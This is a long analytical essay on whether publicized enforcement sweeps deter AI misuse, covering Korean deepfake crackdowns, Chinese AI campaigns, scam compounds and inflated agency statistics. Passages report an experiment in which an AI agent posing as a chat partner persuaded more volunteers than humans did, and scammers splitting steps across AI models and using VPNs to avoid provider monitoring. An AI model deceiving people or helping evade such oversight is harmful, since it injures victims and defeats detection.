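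The commission's count doesn't measure offending either. It may rise because the police and support centers search harder for victims' images and refer more of them. One video can also appear on many sites, and some people who post it may be abroad, where a Korean crackdown would do little to deter them.

But a smaller number of offenders may also be making more videos each. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that in September 2026, police arrested a Seoul police officer who had allegedly spent more than two years making over 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. Another man sold made-to-order deepfakes from 2023 until February 2026, and police caught 112 of his customers. If casual offenders stop while people like these continue with better tools, the police will record fewer cases even as the regulator receives more videos.

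Requests for help give little sign that deepfake abuse has fallen. The state's victim support center handled 1,384 reports of manipulated images in 2024, up from 423 in 2023, according to SCMP's *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI*. Jung's *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (2026) reports that 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger sought the center's help over digital sex crimes of all kinds in 2025, the first time that number exceeded 3,000. The 2025 figure doesn't separate deepfakes from hidden-camera footage or other abuse. It also predates the fall in police cases, so the center's deepfake figures for 2026 should be more informative.

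A direct test would be to count the active deepfake rooms on Telegram and their members before and after each crackdown, much as researchers tracked visits to booter websites. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Police say that during the third crackdown they shut down about 70 illegal sites or deleted the original videos from them, but they don't say how many new ones opened. Police also have incomplete data from foreign messaging services and platforms, which answered 58 percent of their 26,697 requests, according to Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*.

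### China's yearly campaign against AI abuse

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, aims its campaigns at apps and platforms more than at individual offenders. On April 30, 2025, it announced a three-month, two-phase national campaign against AI abuse. The first phase covered illegal AI applications, the labeling of AI-generated content and platforms' ability to detect abuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign "Clear and Bright"*. The targets included tools that "undress" people in photos with one click and unauthorized cloning of faces and voices.

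By June 20, Chinese authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). Eight days earlier, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (TechNode, 2025) had reported more than 820,000 posts removed in Shanghai alone. If the national total includes those posts, Shanghai accounted for most of the removals. That would make sense, because big platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based there, but it also suggests that the total depends heavily on how a few companies count removals.

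These numbers, like the totals of other sweeps, don't measure how much abuse remains. They also combine sexual deepfakes with unregistered AI services and other violations, so it isn't clear how much of the campaign concerned sexual abuse.

Removing an "undressing" app is a form of disruption, and it can stop a teenager who would never have read about the campaign. How long it works depends on how quickly the developer can republish the app under a new name. The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on the platforms, which have licenses and revenue to protect. Some opened channels for reporting harmful AI content, and these can remain in use after a campaign ends.

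The regulator launched another campaign in 2026, covering AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and disinformation. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes the campaigns as an annual enforcement mechanism. Deepfakes were targeted again, which suggests that the 2025 campaign didn't solve the problem, though the regulator might have included them anyway because it runs a campaign every year.

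When a campaign's length is published, developers can stay quiet for three months and then come back, which is the weakness Sherman warned about. There seems to be no study of whether they did. Researchers could check app stores every week for the removed products and close copies. If copies became common within weeks of each campaign ending, the regulator would do better to spread the same work over the year.

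### Operation Cumberland

Europe's best-known sweep of this kind, Operation Cumberland, was much smaller. Police in many countries made simultaneous arrests on February 26, 2025. Danish police led the operation with support from Europol, the European Union's police agency. The suspects allegedly belonged to a group that distributed child sexual abuse images made entirely with AI. Police identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. They had arrested the main suspect, a Dane, three months earlier.

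Police arrested only 9 percent of the people identified. The operation was still much more alarming to members of the group than a typical press release, because they could infer that police might have their names even if officers had not yet contacted them. Outsiders learned only that police could get inside one such group. No published figures show whether members or outsiders changed their behavior.

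Europol said the lack of national legislation against AI-generated abuse images made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators", as quoted in BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. Until a country clearly bans such images, a potential offender there may correctly conclude that the risk of punishment is low, however many arrests are publicized elsewhere.

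Europol also planned an online campaign about "the consequences of using AI for illegal purposes", according to CNN (2025). Like the British search advertisements about online attacks, such a campaign can reach people who don't follow police news. It is probably most useful for people who don't realize they are breaking the law, and Korea's experience suggests there are many of them.

### Teenagers who thought it was a joke

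Unlike most AI fraud, sexual deepfakes are often made by someone young and close to the victim. In July 2026, Korean police caught eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls at their own middle school, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Once a victim complains, a classmate should be far more likely to be caught than a scammer abroad, because investigators don't need to trace money across borders.

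The teenage share of Korea's deepfake suspects fell from 84 percent in the first nine months of 2024 to 69 percent in the first crackdown, 62 percent in the second and 59 percent in the third. The number of teenagers arrested also fell, from about 94 a month in the first crackdown to 75 a month in the second.

The suspects' ages may have changed because the publicity frightened or informed teenagers more than adults, or only because police changed where they looked. The first wave of cases came largely from a scandal about schools, and police later put more effort into undercover work against sellers and their customers, who may be older.

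In August 2024, local education authorities told students that deepfakes were serious offenses and not "mere acts of curiosity", The Korea Times (2024) reported. In an education ministry survey of 2,145 middle and high school students later that year, 89 percent said that sexual deepfakes at school were a crime that should be punished, and 11 percent did not, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause*. Asked about the causes, most students chose pranks. Without a matching survey from before the scandal, we cannot know how much the crackdown contributed to the 89 percent.

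In August 2026, two years after the scandal, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said many young suspects still claimed not to have realized that the offense was serious. Suspects have an obvious reason to say this, but some may know that deepfakes are illegal and still expect little to happen to them.

They would often have been right. The education ministry had warned that students could be expelled, but Daum's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* reports that in 2024 schools in Seoul imposed heavy penalties in only eight of 89 deepfake cases, and schools in Gyeonggi, the surrounding province, in 21 of 181. Children under 14, who made up 72 of the 963 people arrested in the first crackdown, are exempt from criminal punishment. Four of the eight middle school boys went to prosecutors and the other four to a juvenile court. Students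 are likely to hear how their schoolmates were punished, so mild penalties at school may undermine the national police's message.

Harsher sentences may not be needed. Under Becker's rule, a teenager who thinks deepfakes are legal expects no penalty, and his gain may be no more than a laugh with friends, so even a small but likely consequence, such as a police visit to his parents, could outweigh it. A student like this mainly needs to know that the act is a crime, that it hurts the victim and that she will probably find out who did it. Police can tell him all of this in a school talk, with or without a crackdown.

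The police officer accused in Seoul surely knew the law and almost certainly knew about the crackdowns. The man who made deepfakes to order kept selling them during the first crackdown and throughout the second. News of arrests evidently didn't stop either man, and police had to find them one at a time.

Korea could test how much of the decline among teenagers comes from teaching them about deepfakes, which police officers already visit schools to do. If officials chose at random which schools to visit first, researchers could compare anonymous student surveys and new complaints at those schools with those at schools still waiting for a visit. Students in both groups would have heard the same national news about arrests, so any difference would be due to the visits.

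## Which people who misuse AI can a sweep deter?

A sweep is most likely to deter companies with reputations to protect and casual users who hadn't thought about getting caught. Professional fraudsters abroad know that arrests happen, but they expect to avoid arrest and earn far more than they could from honest work. Scam compound bosses tend to move their operations when police raid them, and many of their workers can't stop even if they want to. AI probably makes professionals and compound bosses harder to deter, because one person can defraud more victims with fewer helpers.

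These are rough judgments, and people within each group vary:

| Offender | Hears of sweeps? | Risk they perceive | What they can lose | How easily they can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a name and assets | Yes, through lawyers and trade news | Real | Money, customers, reputation | Hard to leave the business, easy to change an advertisement |
| Young or casual user | Sometimes, from friends, school or forums | Often none | A clean record, standing with family and school | Easy, but many would simply stop |
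| Professional fraudster abroad | Probably, from other fraudsters | Low | Savings and freedom, but little honest income | Easy |
| Boss of a scam compound | Almost certainly | Depends on local protection | Buildings, cash and cryptocurrency | Easy, often to another country |
| Coerced worker | Usually when the police arrive | Arrest, but also violence from the boss | Freedom they may already lack | Nearly impossible without help |

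### Firms and casual users

Enforcement news can change the behavior of firms that haven't been punished, as it did at workplaces near those that OSHA named in press releases. A company that sells AI software is in a similar position. Its customers know its name, and it can drop a false claim and still sell the product, so even a small rise in perceived risk may be enough to deter it.

A seller with a registered company doesn't always belong in this group, though. One who can simply rename the business, as FBA Machine's owner did, is more like a professional fraudster.

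Young and casual users often see no risk. Many of the South Korean teenagers caught with deepfakes told the police they had seen none. There seems to be no study of what young AI users say to one another after a wave of arrests. The closest evidence is about customers of booters, websites that sell online attacks.

Customers of booter sites took few precautions. *Assessing the Aftermath* examined 2.7 million visits to these sites after the police had seized them. Only 2.3 percent of visits came through a detectable proxy, which hides the user's internet address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. People who launder cryptocurrency are much more careful, and use anonymous connections for over 60 percent of their transactions with "mixing" services.

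People who don't hide are easy to trace, so the police can truthfully tell them that their risk is higher than they think. After the seizures, weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months, and many forum posts about attacks warned others not to discuss them or pointed out that they were illegal. But some of the customers who stopped posting may just have moved to another booter, since the number of attacks soon recovered.

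### Professional fraudsters abroad

Barnor, Ansong and Boateng, in *Cybercrime and socioeconomic realities*, interviewed 13 men in Ghana who had committed romance fraud. The men reported earning $500 to $8,000 a month, while the average formal wage in Ghana is about $200. They thought detection was unlikely because the police had limited capacity and the victims lived in other countries. One 27-year-old said, "The risk is there, yes, but the reward… it's not comparable."

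Low wages also mean these men have less to lose. Someone on the average wage would lose $2,400 in pay during a year in prison, which a fraudster in the middle of the reported range earns in less than a month. Prison does other harm too, and a former fraudster remembered the stress of "always looking over your shoulder".

But fear mostly made the men more careful. One bought phones and laptops with cash, moved often and worked from an apartment rented under a false name. If a sweep raises the perceived risk for people like him, they may spend more on hiding and keep committing fraud. The interviews took place between 2018 and 2023, so they can't show how Ghanaian fraudsters reacted to the raids of September 2026.

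People who learn fraud from friends should hear about arrests without a press conference. *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* (Soares and Lazarus, 2024) covers 50 men whom Nigeria's financial crimes agency had convicted in 2023 and 2024. Forty of them had learned romance fraud from friends, and those friends would probably hear about a conviction.

Hearing about these convictions might not worry an experienced fraudster. Three quarters of the convicted men were undergraduates, and the victims in all 50 cases lost a combined $31,488, about $630 per offender. One of the Ghanaians could earn that much in a few days in a good month. The files came from one regional office, so they may not represent convictions elsewhere in Nigeria.

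### Bosses and workers in scam compounds

Raids on scam compounds usually miss the people who profit most. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent followed scripts to find victims and win their trust. They then had to hand the victims over to senior staff, who took the money.

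Cambodia has carried out one of the largest crackdowns on this industry. Between July 2025 and October 2026, its authorities raided 972 sites, deported 23,760 foreigners, and charged and detained 5,032 suspects, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reported that the government said in August 2026 no compounds remained.

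Amnesty International found 86 scam compounds operating in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The rise doesn't necessarily mean the industry grew, because Amnesty also saw signs that big compounds were splitting into smaller ones. The government may also have closed many sites between April and August.

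Many of the scammers targeted by Cambodia's crackdown left the country. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a group that rented a hotel in Vietnam in June 2026 and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. Vietnamese police charged 89 people in October. In Sri Lanka, police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Officials and researchers there blamed syndicates that had left Cambodia and Myanmar for Sri Lanka, which has relaxed visa rules and weaker enforcement.

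As early as 2023, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said that crackdowns in Cambodia and the Philippines had caused "a partial displacement", as quoted in The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023). By 2025, UNODC was warning of a "potentially irreversible spillover", Taipei Times (2025) reported. One destination was Nigeria, where police arrested 792 people, 148 of them Chinese, in a single raid in December 2024, according to Global Voices (2025).

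Raids explain only part of this movement. Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC attributed it partly to the natural growth of a profitable industry and partly to hedging against future disruption (Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*). Bosses who hedged were responding to the perceived risk of more raids by opening branches elsewhere, much as drivers in Rajasthan took another road.

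Moving has also become cheap. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation would cost less than $4,000 to start, because scammers can buy scripts, stolen data and money laundering on Telegram. Losing a rented hotel floor and some second-hand phones is a small penalty. The new operations may earn less than the old compounds, though, and if so, the crackdown achieved something.

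Bosses seem to fear some authorities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese AI models because of possible government surveillance. The group in Vietnam avoided hiring local staff or targeting local victims so that it wouldn't attract the police. In both cases, the bosses changed how they ran the fraud out of fear, but they didn't give it up.

The bosses may have judged their risk correctly. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the US aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities had arrested forced laborers but avoided acting against most owners and managers. Bosses who see this learn that a raid is unlikely to lead to their own arrest. However, pressure on those at the top has increased. In June 2026, the US Treasury acted against the alleged second-in-command of Cambodia's Prince Group, according to Tech Policy Press.

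Sweeps are unlikely to deter trafficked workers. They may be beaten the same day if they refuse to scam, while arrest is only a possibility and could even be a way out. The threat of prosecution may also make them less willing to approach the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near the Cambodian town of Poipet whose members used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some of their conversations touched on apparent escape attempts and whether trafficked people could face charges.

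Le reports that more people now apply voluntarily to work in scam compounds, and that since a crackdown on Chinese-language recruitment channels, more have posted résumés listing the scam teams they managed and the countries they targeted. A sweep might deter some of these applicants, because they can still choose other work. But those who openly advertise their experience in fraud don't appear very worried about being caught.

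### What AI changes for scammers

AI has made it much easier to deceive people in a foreign language. From late 2024 onward, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in a victim's messages and got back a fluent reply in Arabic, Spanish or French, in whatever tone the persona required. A boss therefore no longer needs to find Portuguese speakers to target Brazil. Operators also routinely used face-swapping for short video calls.

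It is less clear that AI turns beginners into competent criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums up to July 2026. They found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who already had skills, while novices got more use out of ready-made scripts. AI mattered more in romance fraud and in running large numbers of fake accounts. These forums are open to anyone, so the study could have missed what professional gangs do in private.

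AI can also replace accomplices. One forum user wrote in early 2025 that he answered clients in a cloned voice and, if they wanted proof, appeared on a live deepfake video call. He might once have needed a partner to play the part, and a partner can be arrested or inform on him. But scammers still hire people for this. In October 2026, Le found an advertisement on Telegram offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model in Pakistan, apparently to appear on video calls with victims. If bosses will pay that much for a real person, a deepfake must still be a poor substitute in some scams.

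Text conversations are easier to automate. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18 percent. The sample was small, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. But the models in the experiment are now well over a year old.

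The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. Successful raids on compounds could speed up the switch to AI, because they make a building full of workers more expensive to run while AI gets cheaper. An automated operation would also have nothing to raid except a few computers.

### How much more certainty would it take?

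Automation could affect a fraudster's decision under Becker's rule. Suppose that conviction would cost him $400,000, and that he can run a scam either with four helpers or alone with AI.

| Invented figures for one year | With four helpers | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 50 | 200 |
| Average loss per victim | $1,000 | $600 |
| Costs | $30,000, mostly wages | $20,000, mostly software and accounts |
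| Gain | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of punishment | 6% | 8% |
| Chance of punishment per victim | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Expected penalty | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| Chance needed to deter him | More than 5% | More than 25% |

A scammer who uses AI instead of helpers leaves four times as many victims who can complain, but no helpers for the police to arrest and question. His yearly chance of punishment therefore rises only from 6 to 8 percent, and his chance of punishment per victim falls by two thirds. The AI scam is worth the risk to him, although the scam with helpers isn't. To deter him, the authorities would have to more than triple his yearly chance of punishment, from 8 to over 25 percent.

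Investigators could almost reach that level by restoring the pre-AI chance of catching an offender, since 0.12 percent per victim comes to about 24 percent over 200 victims. They wouldn't have to solve a larger share of cases than they did before AI, but they would have to maintain that share with four times as many victims and no accomplices to question.

A sweep that doubled the offender's estimate of the risk from 8 to 16 percent would not deter him. Deterring him with a harsher penalty instead would require one he considered as bad as losing more than $1.25 million, which is difficult if he has few assets.

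The result depends heavily on how much each victim loses. If the average loss fell to $200, the AI scam would bring in only $20,000 after costs, and an 8 percent chance of punishment would be more than enough to deter it. This could happen if many people ran the same scam. Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining of crowded markets and warier victims, and some romance scammers said they were losing targets to companion chatbots. AI may therefore make some kinds of fraud less profitable for the average offender, even if the best-organized gangs do very well.

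### Why AI could also make deterrence easier

People who take up fraud because AI makes it easy may be more cautious than professionals. A student who expects to make $4,000 from fraud and would count a conviction as a $400,000 loss should stop once he thinks the chance of conviction is above 1 percent. Nobody seems to have tested whether newcomers are this cautious. The Nigerian convictions at least show that students get caught, so a warning aimed at them would be credible.

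A scammer who uses a commercial chatbot also leaves a written record of the fraud with the company that runs it, whereas a human helper can forget details or refuse to talk. OpenAI investigated the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, found fake personas, forged documents and staff records, and passed information to the authorities. It banned the accounts but reported no arrests. If prosecutors used such records to convict people and said so publicly, scammers would have a concrete reason to think the risk is higher.

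Some offenders would respond to a sweep by hiding better. Of the 34 insiders who discussed AI, 30 said that operators used virtual private networks, which conceal a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Offenders may also use different AI models for different steps, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so that no single company sees the whole scheme. Or they can avoid surveillance by running a model on their own computers, although forum users told one another that such models were slower and less capable.

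Potential victims can use AI too. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product this way, and the ratio counts uses, not money saved or stolen. But each potential victim who checks a suspicious message and then ignores it reduces the scammer's gain, whether or not the scammer fears the police.

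Investigators can use AI too, as Medicare's analysts already do to find suspicious bills. Tech Policy Press reported that in early 2026, FBI agents went to help Thai authorities review thousands of phones from a closed compound in Myanmar. Software that translates the messages and links aliases across phones could make such a review much faster and help identify the managers who gave the orders. Police would still need a government willing to arrest those managers.

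## Do sweeps favor easy and visible targets?

Critics of sweeps argue that agencies judged by case counts and headlines will choose quick, winnable and newsworthy cases, and will neglect harder cases and the conditions that let new offenders replace the old ones. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do is easier to pursue, for example, because it has an office and a lawyer and often settles, whereas the boss of a scam compound is usually abroad and may have local protection.

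Critics are right that announcing totals gives agencies an incentive to pursue easy cases, and officials have sometimes announced totals that were badly wrong. It is much less clear that agencies let serious offenders go to pursue easy cases. The criticism also applies to some sweeps against AI misuse more than others.

### How officials arrive at a headline total

In October 2012, US Attorney General Eric Holder announced the results of a year-long sweep against people who cheated struggling homeowners, for example by charging a fee to stop a foreclosure and then doing nothing. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Efforts to Address Mortgage Fraud* (2014) describes how officials compiled the numbers. The FBI sent the participating agencies a spreadsheet to fill in, checked the replies for duplicates but little else, and passed on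 the totals four days before the press conference. Ten months later, it corrected them:

| Distressed Homeowner Initiative | Announced, October 2012 | Corrected, August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 530 | 107 |
| Victims in criminal cases | 73,000 | 17,185 |
| Losses in criminal cases | $1 billion | $95 million |
| Losses in civil cases | $37 million | $54 million |

According to the correction added to the Justice Department's *Financial Fraud Enforcement Task Force Members Reveal Results of Distressed Homeowner Initiative*, the original total counted people convicted or sentenced that year as if they were newly charged. It also included mortgage frauds against victims other than distressed homeowners. Losses in civil cases were higher than announced, so officials hadn't simply picked the most impressive figures. But they had announced charges against 172 "executives", although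 the agencies had marked 98 of them as "Other", "Unknown" or "N", which apparently meant "no". The department kept using the faulty totals in press releases for months after its staff had lost confidence in them.

The audit also found that the sweep's prominence was a poor guide to the government's priorities. The Justice Department publicly called mortgage fraud a high priority, but the FBI's criminal division ranked it as the lowest threat in its lowest category of crime.

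The Justice Department's scam total from November 2026 covers more than eight months and again mixes new charges with verdicts and sentences, this time adding extraditions. The department disclosed the mixture, so it did not repeat the error of 2012, but the total is still hard to interpret. Suppose prosecutors charge 400 people every year, and courts sentence the 400 people charged the year before. Each yearly total would be 800, and every defendant would appear in two totals.

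Dollar figures are even easier to misread. The billed amount is what defendants asked insurers to pay. Intended loss is what they hoped to get, which may be much less, because Medicare pays fixed rates that are often far below what a provider bills. The amount paid is what they received. The group in Operation Gold Rush allegedly billed about 15 times as much as the defendants in the first Chicago case over faked consent, but insurers paid it only a little more than twice as much, because Medicare stopped nearly all payments to the group.

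Health Capital Topics' *The 2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026) reports that officials also announced they were seeking more than $10 billion in 25 civil actions and had settled 48 others for $73 million. Neither sum, nor the $6.5 billion in the headline, is the amount insurers lost.

Most of a sweep's defendants can also come from different cases than most of its money. In the 2026 takedown, 295 of the 455 defendants (65 percent) faced charges over false claims to Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes. Those claims came to $518 million, only 8 percent of the total. The takedown could set a record for Medicaid defendants while a few huge schemes supplied most of the money in the headline.

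### Do counts change which cases agencies bring?

The best evidence comes from the SEC, which used to celebrate record case numbers almost every year. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) reviewed fifteen years of its cases. Nearly half of the record 755 enforcement actions the SEC reported in fiscal 2014 were repeat proceedings or cases that hardly anyone contested. There were 254 follow-on proceedings, in which the SEC typically seeks to bar someone from the industry after winning a case over the same conduct. Another 112 actions targeted companies that had stopped filing financial reports, most of them empty shells that never responded.

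One investigation could also produce many actions. The SEC investigated a man who had set up twenty mining companies with misleading documents, and reported this as twenty enforcement actions. After removing repeats, Velikonja found that the SEC's core enforcement had not grown between 2002 and 2014. The money totals were inflated too, since the SEC had collected only about half of the $4.17 billion in payments it ordered in fiscal 2014.

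Velikonja found no evidence that the SEC split cases deliberately to raise its count, and the law sometimes requires separate proceedings. Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency disagreed with a number of observations in a draft of the study, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015).

Other agencies' figures have similar problems. Velikonja noticed that the FTC reported returning $38.6 million to consumers in 2014 in its annual report, but $65.2 million on its website. Auditors working for Congress later found that the SEC's enforcement division had no written procedures for compiling or checking the statistics in its annual report (GAO's *Division of Enforcement Should Document Its Procedures for Generating Public Reports* (2019)). Staff said the law didn't require the report, but the SEC agreed to write procedures.

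Agencies have reason to want high enforcement numbers, because they cite them when asking Congress for money, and Congress has threatened to cut the budgets of agencies that miss their targets. *The SEC and Shifting Away from Stats*, a post about the study on the blog The Race to the Bottom, argues that ever-rising statistics have little value beyond reducing the criticism that a drop would bring.

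It is harder to show that this pressure changed which cases the SEC brought. Velikonja's most suggestive example is Rule 105, which bars investors from betting against a stock shortly before buying new shares of it in a public offering. The SEC doesn't have to prove intent, so these cases are quick. It brought two in fiscal 2012, 23 in 2013 and 30 in 2014. Most of the 2013 and 2014 cases came in September, the last month of its fiscal year. Over the same period, the number of people and firms it newly sued in court for other kinds of market manipulation fell from 117 to 56.

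This pattern looks like easy cases displacing hard ones, but the number sued in court recovered to 134 in fiscal 2015, so the drop may have been temporary or partly random. Staff in many organizations also rush to finish work before a deadline, whether or not anyone publishes a count.

### The argument for pursuing minor violations

The SEC's leaders pursued small cases on purpose. In a speech published by the SEC (2013), its chair, Mary Jo White, compared the policy to New York's policing in the 1990s. Police there pursued graffiti artists and subway turnstile jumpers, on the theory that unrepaired broken windows invite worse crime. White argued that ignoring small violations would teach the industry to treat the law as toothless. She wanted the SEC to be "felt and feared" in more places than people would expect given its limited staff.

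White was trying to raise perceived risk above the true risk, much like Sherman's bluff. She did not intend to drop the large cases, and listed several that the SEC was pursuing. But she offered no data showing that minor securities violations lead to major fraud.

In one typical sweep under the policy, in September 2014, the SEC penalized 28 company insiders and six companies a total of $2.6 million over late reports about shareholdings and trades. It did not allege intentional wrongdoing, according to Mintz's *SEC Uses Data Analytics to Identify and Punish Late Form Filers* (2014). The SEC has repeated such sweeps several times, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Picks up Multiple Companies and Insiders with Late Filings*. It evidently kept finding offenders, although late filing may have become less common between sweeps.

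The SEC's current leaders reject this approach. In April 2026, the agency said its predecessors had misused resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers", in a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It objected especially to 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties against firms that had failed to keep records of employees' messages. It said these actions had identified no direct harm to investors.

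The same statement reported $17.9 billion in monetary orders for fiscal 2025. This was a record, but $14.9 billion of it came from a single old Ponzi scheme, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC did explain that the total was only $2.7 billion excluding that scheme and sums that defendants' payments in other cases had covered.

An agency that stops pursuing high case counts won't necessarily take on harder cases. The SEC brought 22 percent fewer actions in fiscal 2025 than the year before, which the advocacy group Better Markets (2026) considers a precipitous decline in enforcement. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC brought 60 actions, compared with an average of 143 in the same quarter of the previous eight years (Brattle, *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, 2026). The SEC says it now concentrates on fraud, and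 that such cases can take two years or more. If so, the number of serious fraud cases should rise by about 2028, and if it doesn't, the SEC will have brought fewer cases without taking on harder ones.

### Does the charge fit AI misuse?

The sweeps and cases differ a lot:

| Enforcement | What supports the charge | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation AI Comply, 2024 | It targeted five fairly small companies and no large platform | Two sellers had allegedly taken over $40 million, and the Rytr case was legally ambitious |
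| Convictions of 50 romance scammers in Nigeria | Most were students, and losses averaged about $630 per offender | The files came from one regional office |
| Cambodia's raids on scam compounds | A former aid consultant said police had spared most owners and managers | Some compounds did close |
| US scam crackdown, 2026 | The total doesn't separate bosses from workers | Prosecutors charged some alleged managers and recruiters |
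| Health care takedown, 2026 | Most defendants were in Medicaid cases, which involved little of the money | Authorities brought suspects back from Cyprus, Estonia and the Philippines |
| South Korea's third deepfake crackdown | 59 percent of suspects were teenagers | Police also went undercover |

The FTC's focus on small sellers in Operation AI Comply is weak evidence that it unfairly spared large platforms, because the two seldom do the same thing. A person who sells worthless online shops lies directly to customers, whereas a platform that carries a deepfake advertisement usually didn't write it, and US law protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Agencies may also have learned from the reversal of the Rytr case that small sellers are safer targets than toolmakers.

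Not all of the SEC's AI-washing cases are trivial. The agency charged the founder of the startup Nate with raising more than $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI.

To show that an agency avoids hard targets, researchers would need to know which cases it turned down. The SEC took a small step toward this in April, when it revealed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing an action. It closed 1,095 this way in fiscal 2025, more than twice the number of actions it filed. If it also published the sizes of the firms and its reasons for closing each matter, outsiders could check whether large firms avoid action more often than small ones with similar evidence against them.

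The charge is more convincing for scam compounds. Police who arrested everyone in the Myanmar scam operation that Gressel and colleagues described could announce 300 arrests, about 260 of them low-level workers. If they put the same effort into catching the three owners, they could announce only three. Low-level workers may still be useful witnesses against their bosses, so arresting them isn't always a mistake, but a count of arrests doesn't show whether those arrests led to anything further.

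The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found the same gap in the mortgage data. Prosecutors' records didn't show whether a defendant had organized a fraud or was only a straw buyer, someone who lends their name to a purchase. The office recommended recording each defendant's position, and suggested that prosecuting senior people might deter fraud across an organization or industry. Officials announcing a sweep against scammers could report the same information, along with how many of the workers were trafficking victims.

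### When an easy case is worth bringing

An easy case can be the best use of an investigator's time. Suppose a team can either sue ten small AI sellers or spend the same year pursuing one fraud ring that takes $5 million annually. Each small case prevents $200,000 in losses, mostly because other sellers hear about it and drop their false claims, so the ten cases prevent $2 million. If the team has a 30 percent chance of stopping the ring, pursuing it prevents $1.5 million on average in the first year, and the small cases are better. With a 50 percent chance, the average rises to $2.5 million, and the ring is the better target.

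An agency judged by its case count would choose the small sellers even if each case against them prevented only $20,000 in losses. It couldn't tell from the count when to stop bringing easy cases.

Identifiable firms may also be the targets that publicity deters most, as the research on OSHA's press releases suggests. An agency could be right to concentrate its announcements on them, provided it uses other methods against anonymous scammers. However, some offenders in the robocall cases were easy to name but hard to collect from, so announcing record fines against them achieved little.

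An easy case can set a precedent, as defenders also argue, when a judge rules on a disputed question, but agencies settle most easy cases. In fiscal 2014, 52 percent of the defendants in new SEC cases, excluding routine filing cases, had settled before the SEC filed the case. Other firms can learn from a settlement what the agency objects to, but not whether a court would agree. The Rytr order was a settlement, and the FTC could cancel it without asking a court.

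Some cases that look trivial remove a tool that criminals use. Between 2005 and 2014, the SEC revoked the stock registrations of 4,075 companies that had stopped filing reports. Fraudsters can use such empty shell companies to push up the price of worthless stock with false news and then sell it. Velikonja objects to counting these cases alongside serious fraud cases, but welcomes the effort to make manipulation harder.

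Health care strike forces are a good counterexample to the charge that sweeps favor easy and visible targets, because billing records allowed them to go to districts with a disproportionate share of the fraud. Police have no comparable record of everyone who clones a voice, so they may work on the cases that victims happen to report.

### Harm to the accused and to honest firms

Publicity can punish people before a court rules. Damage to reputation seems to have made OSHA's press releases effective, but it also hurts innocent defendants. Officials announce a sweep when cases begin, so the accusation gets most of the attention, and a dismissal two years later may get hardly any.

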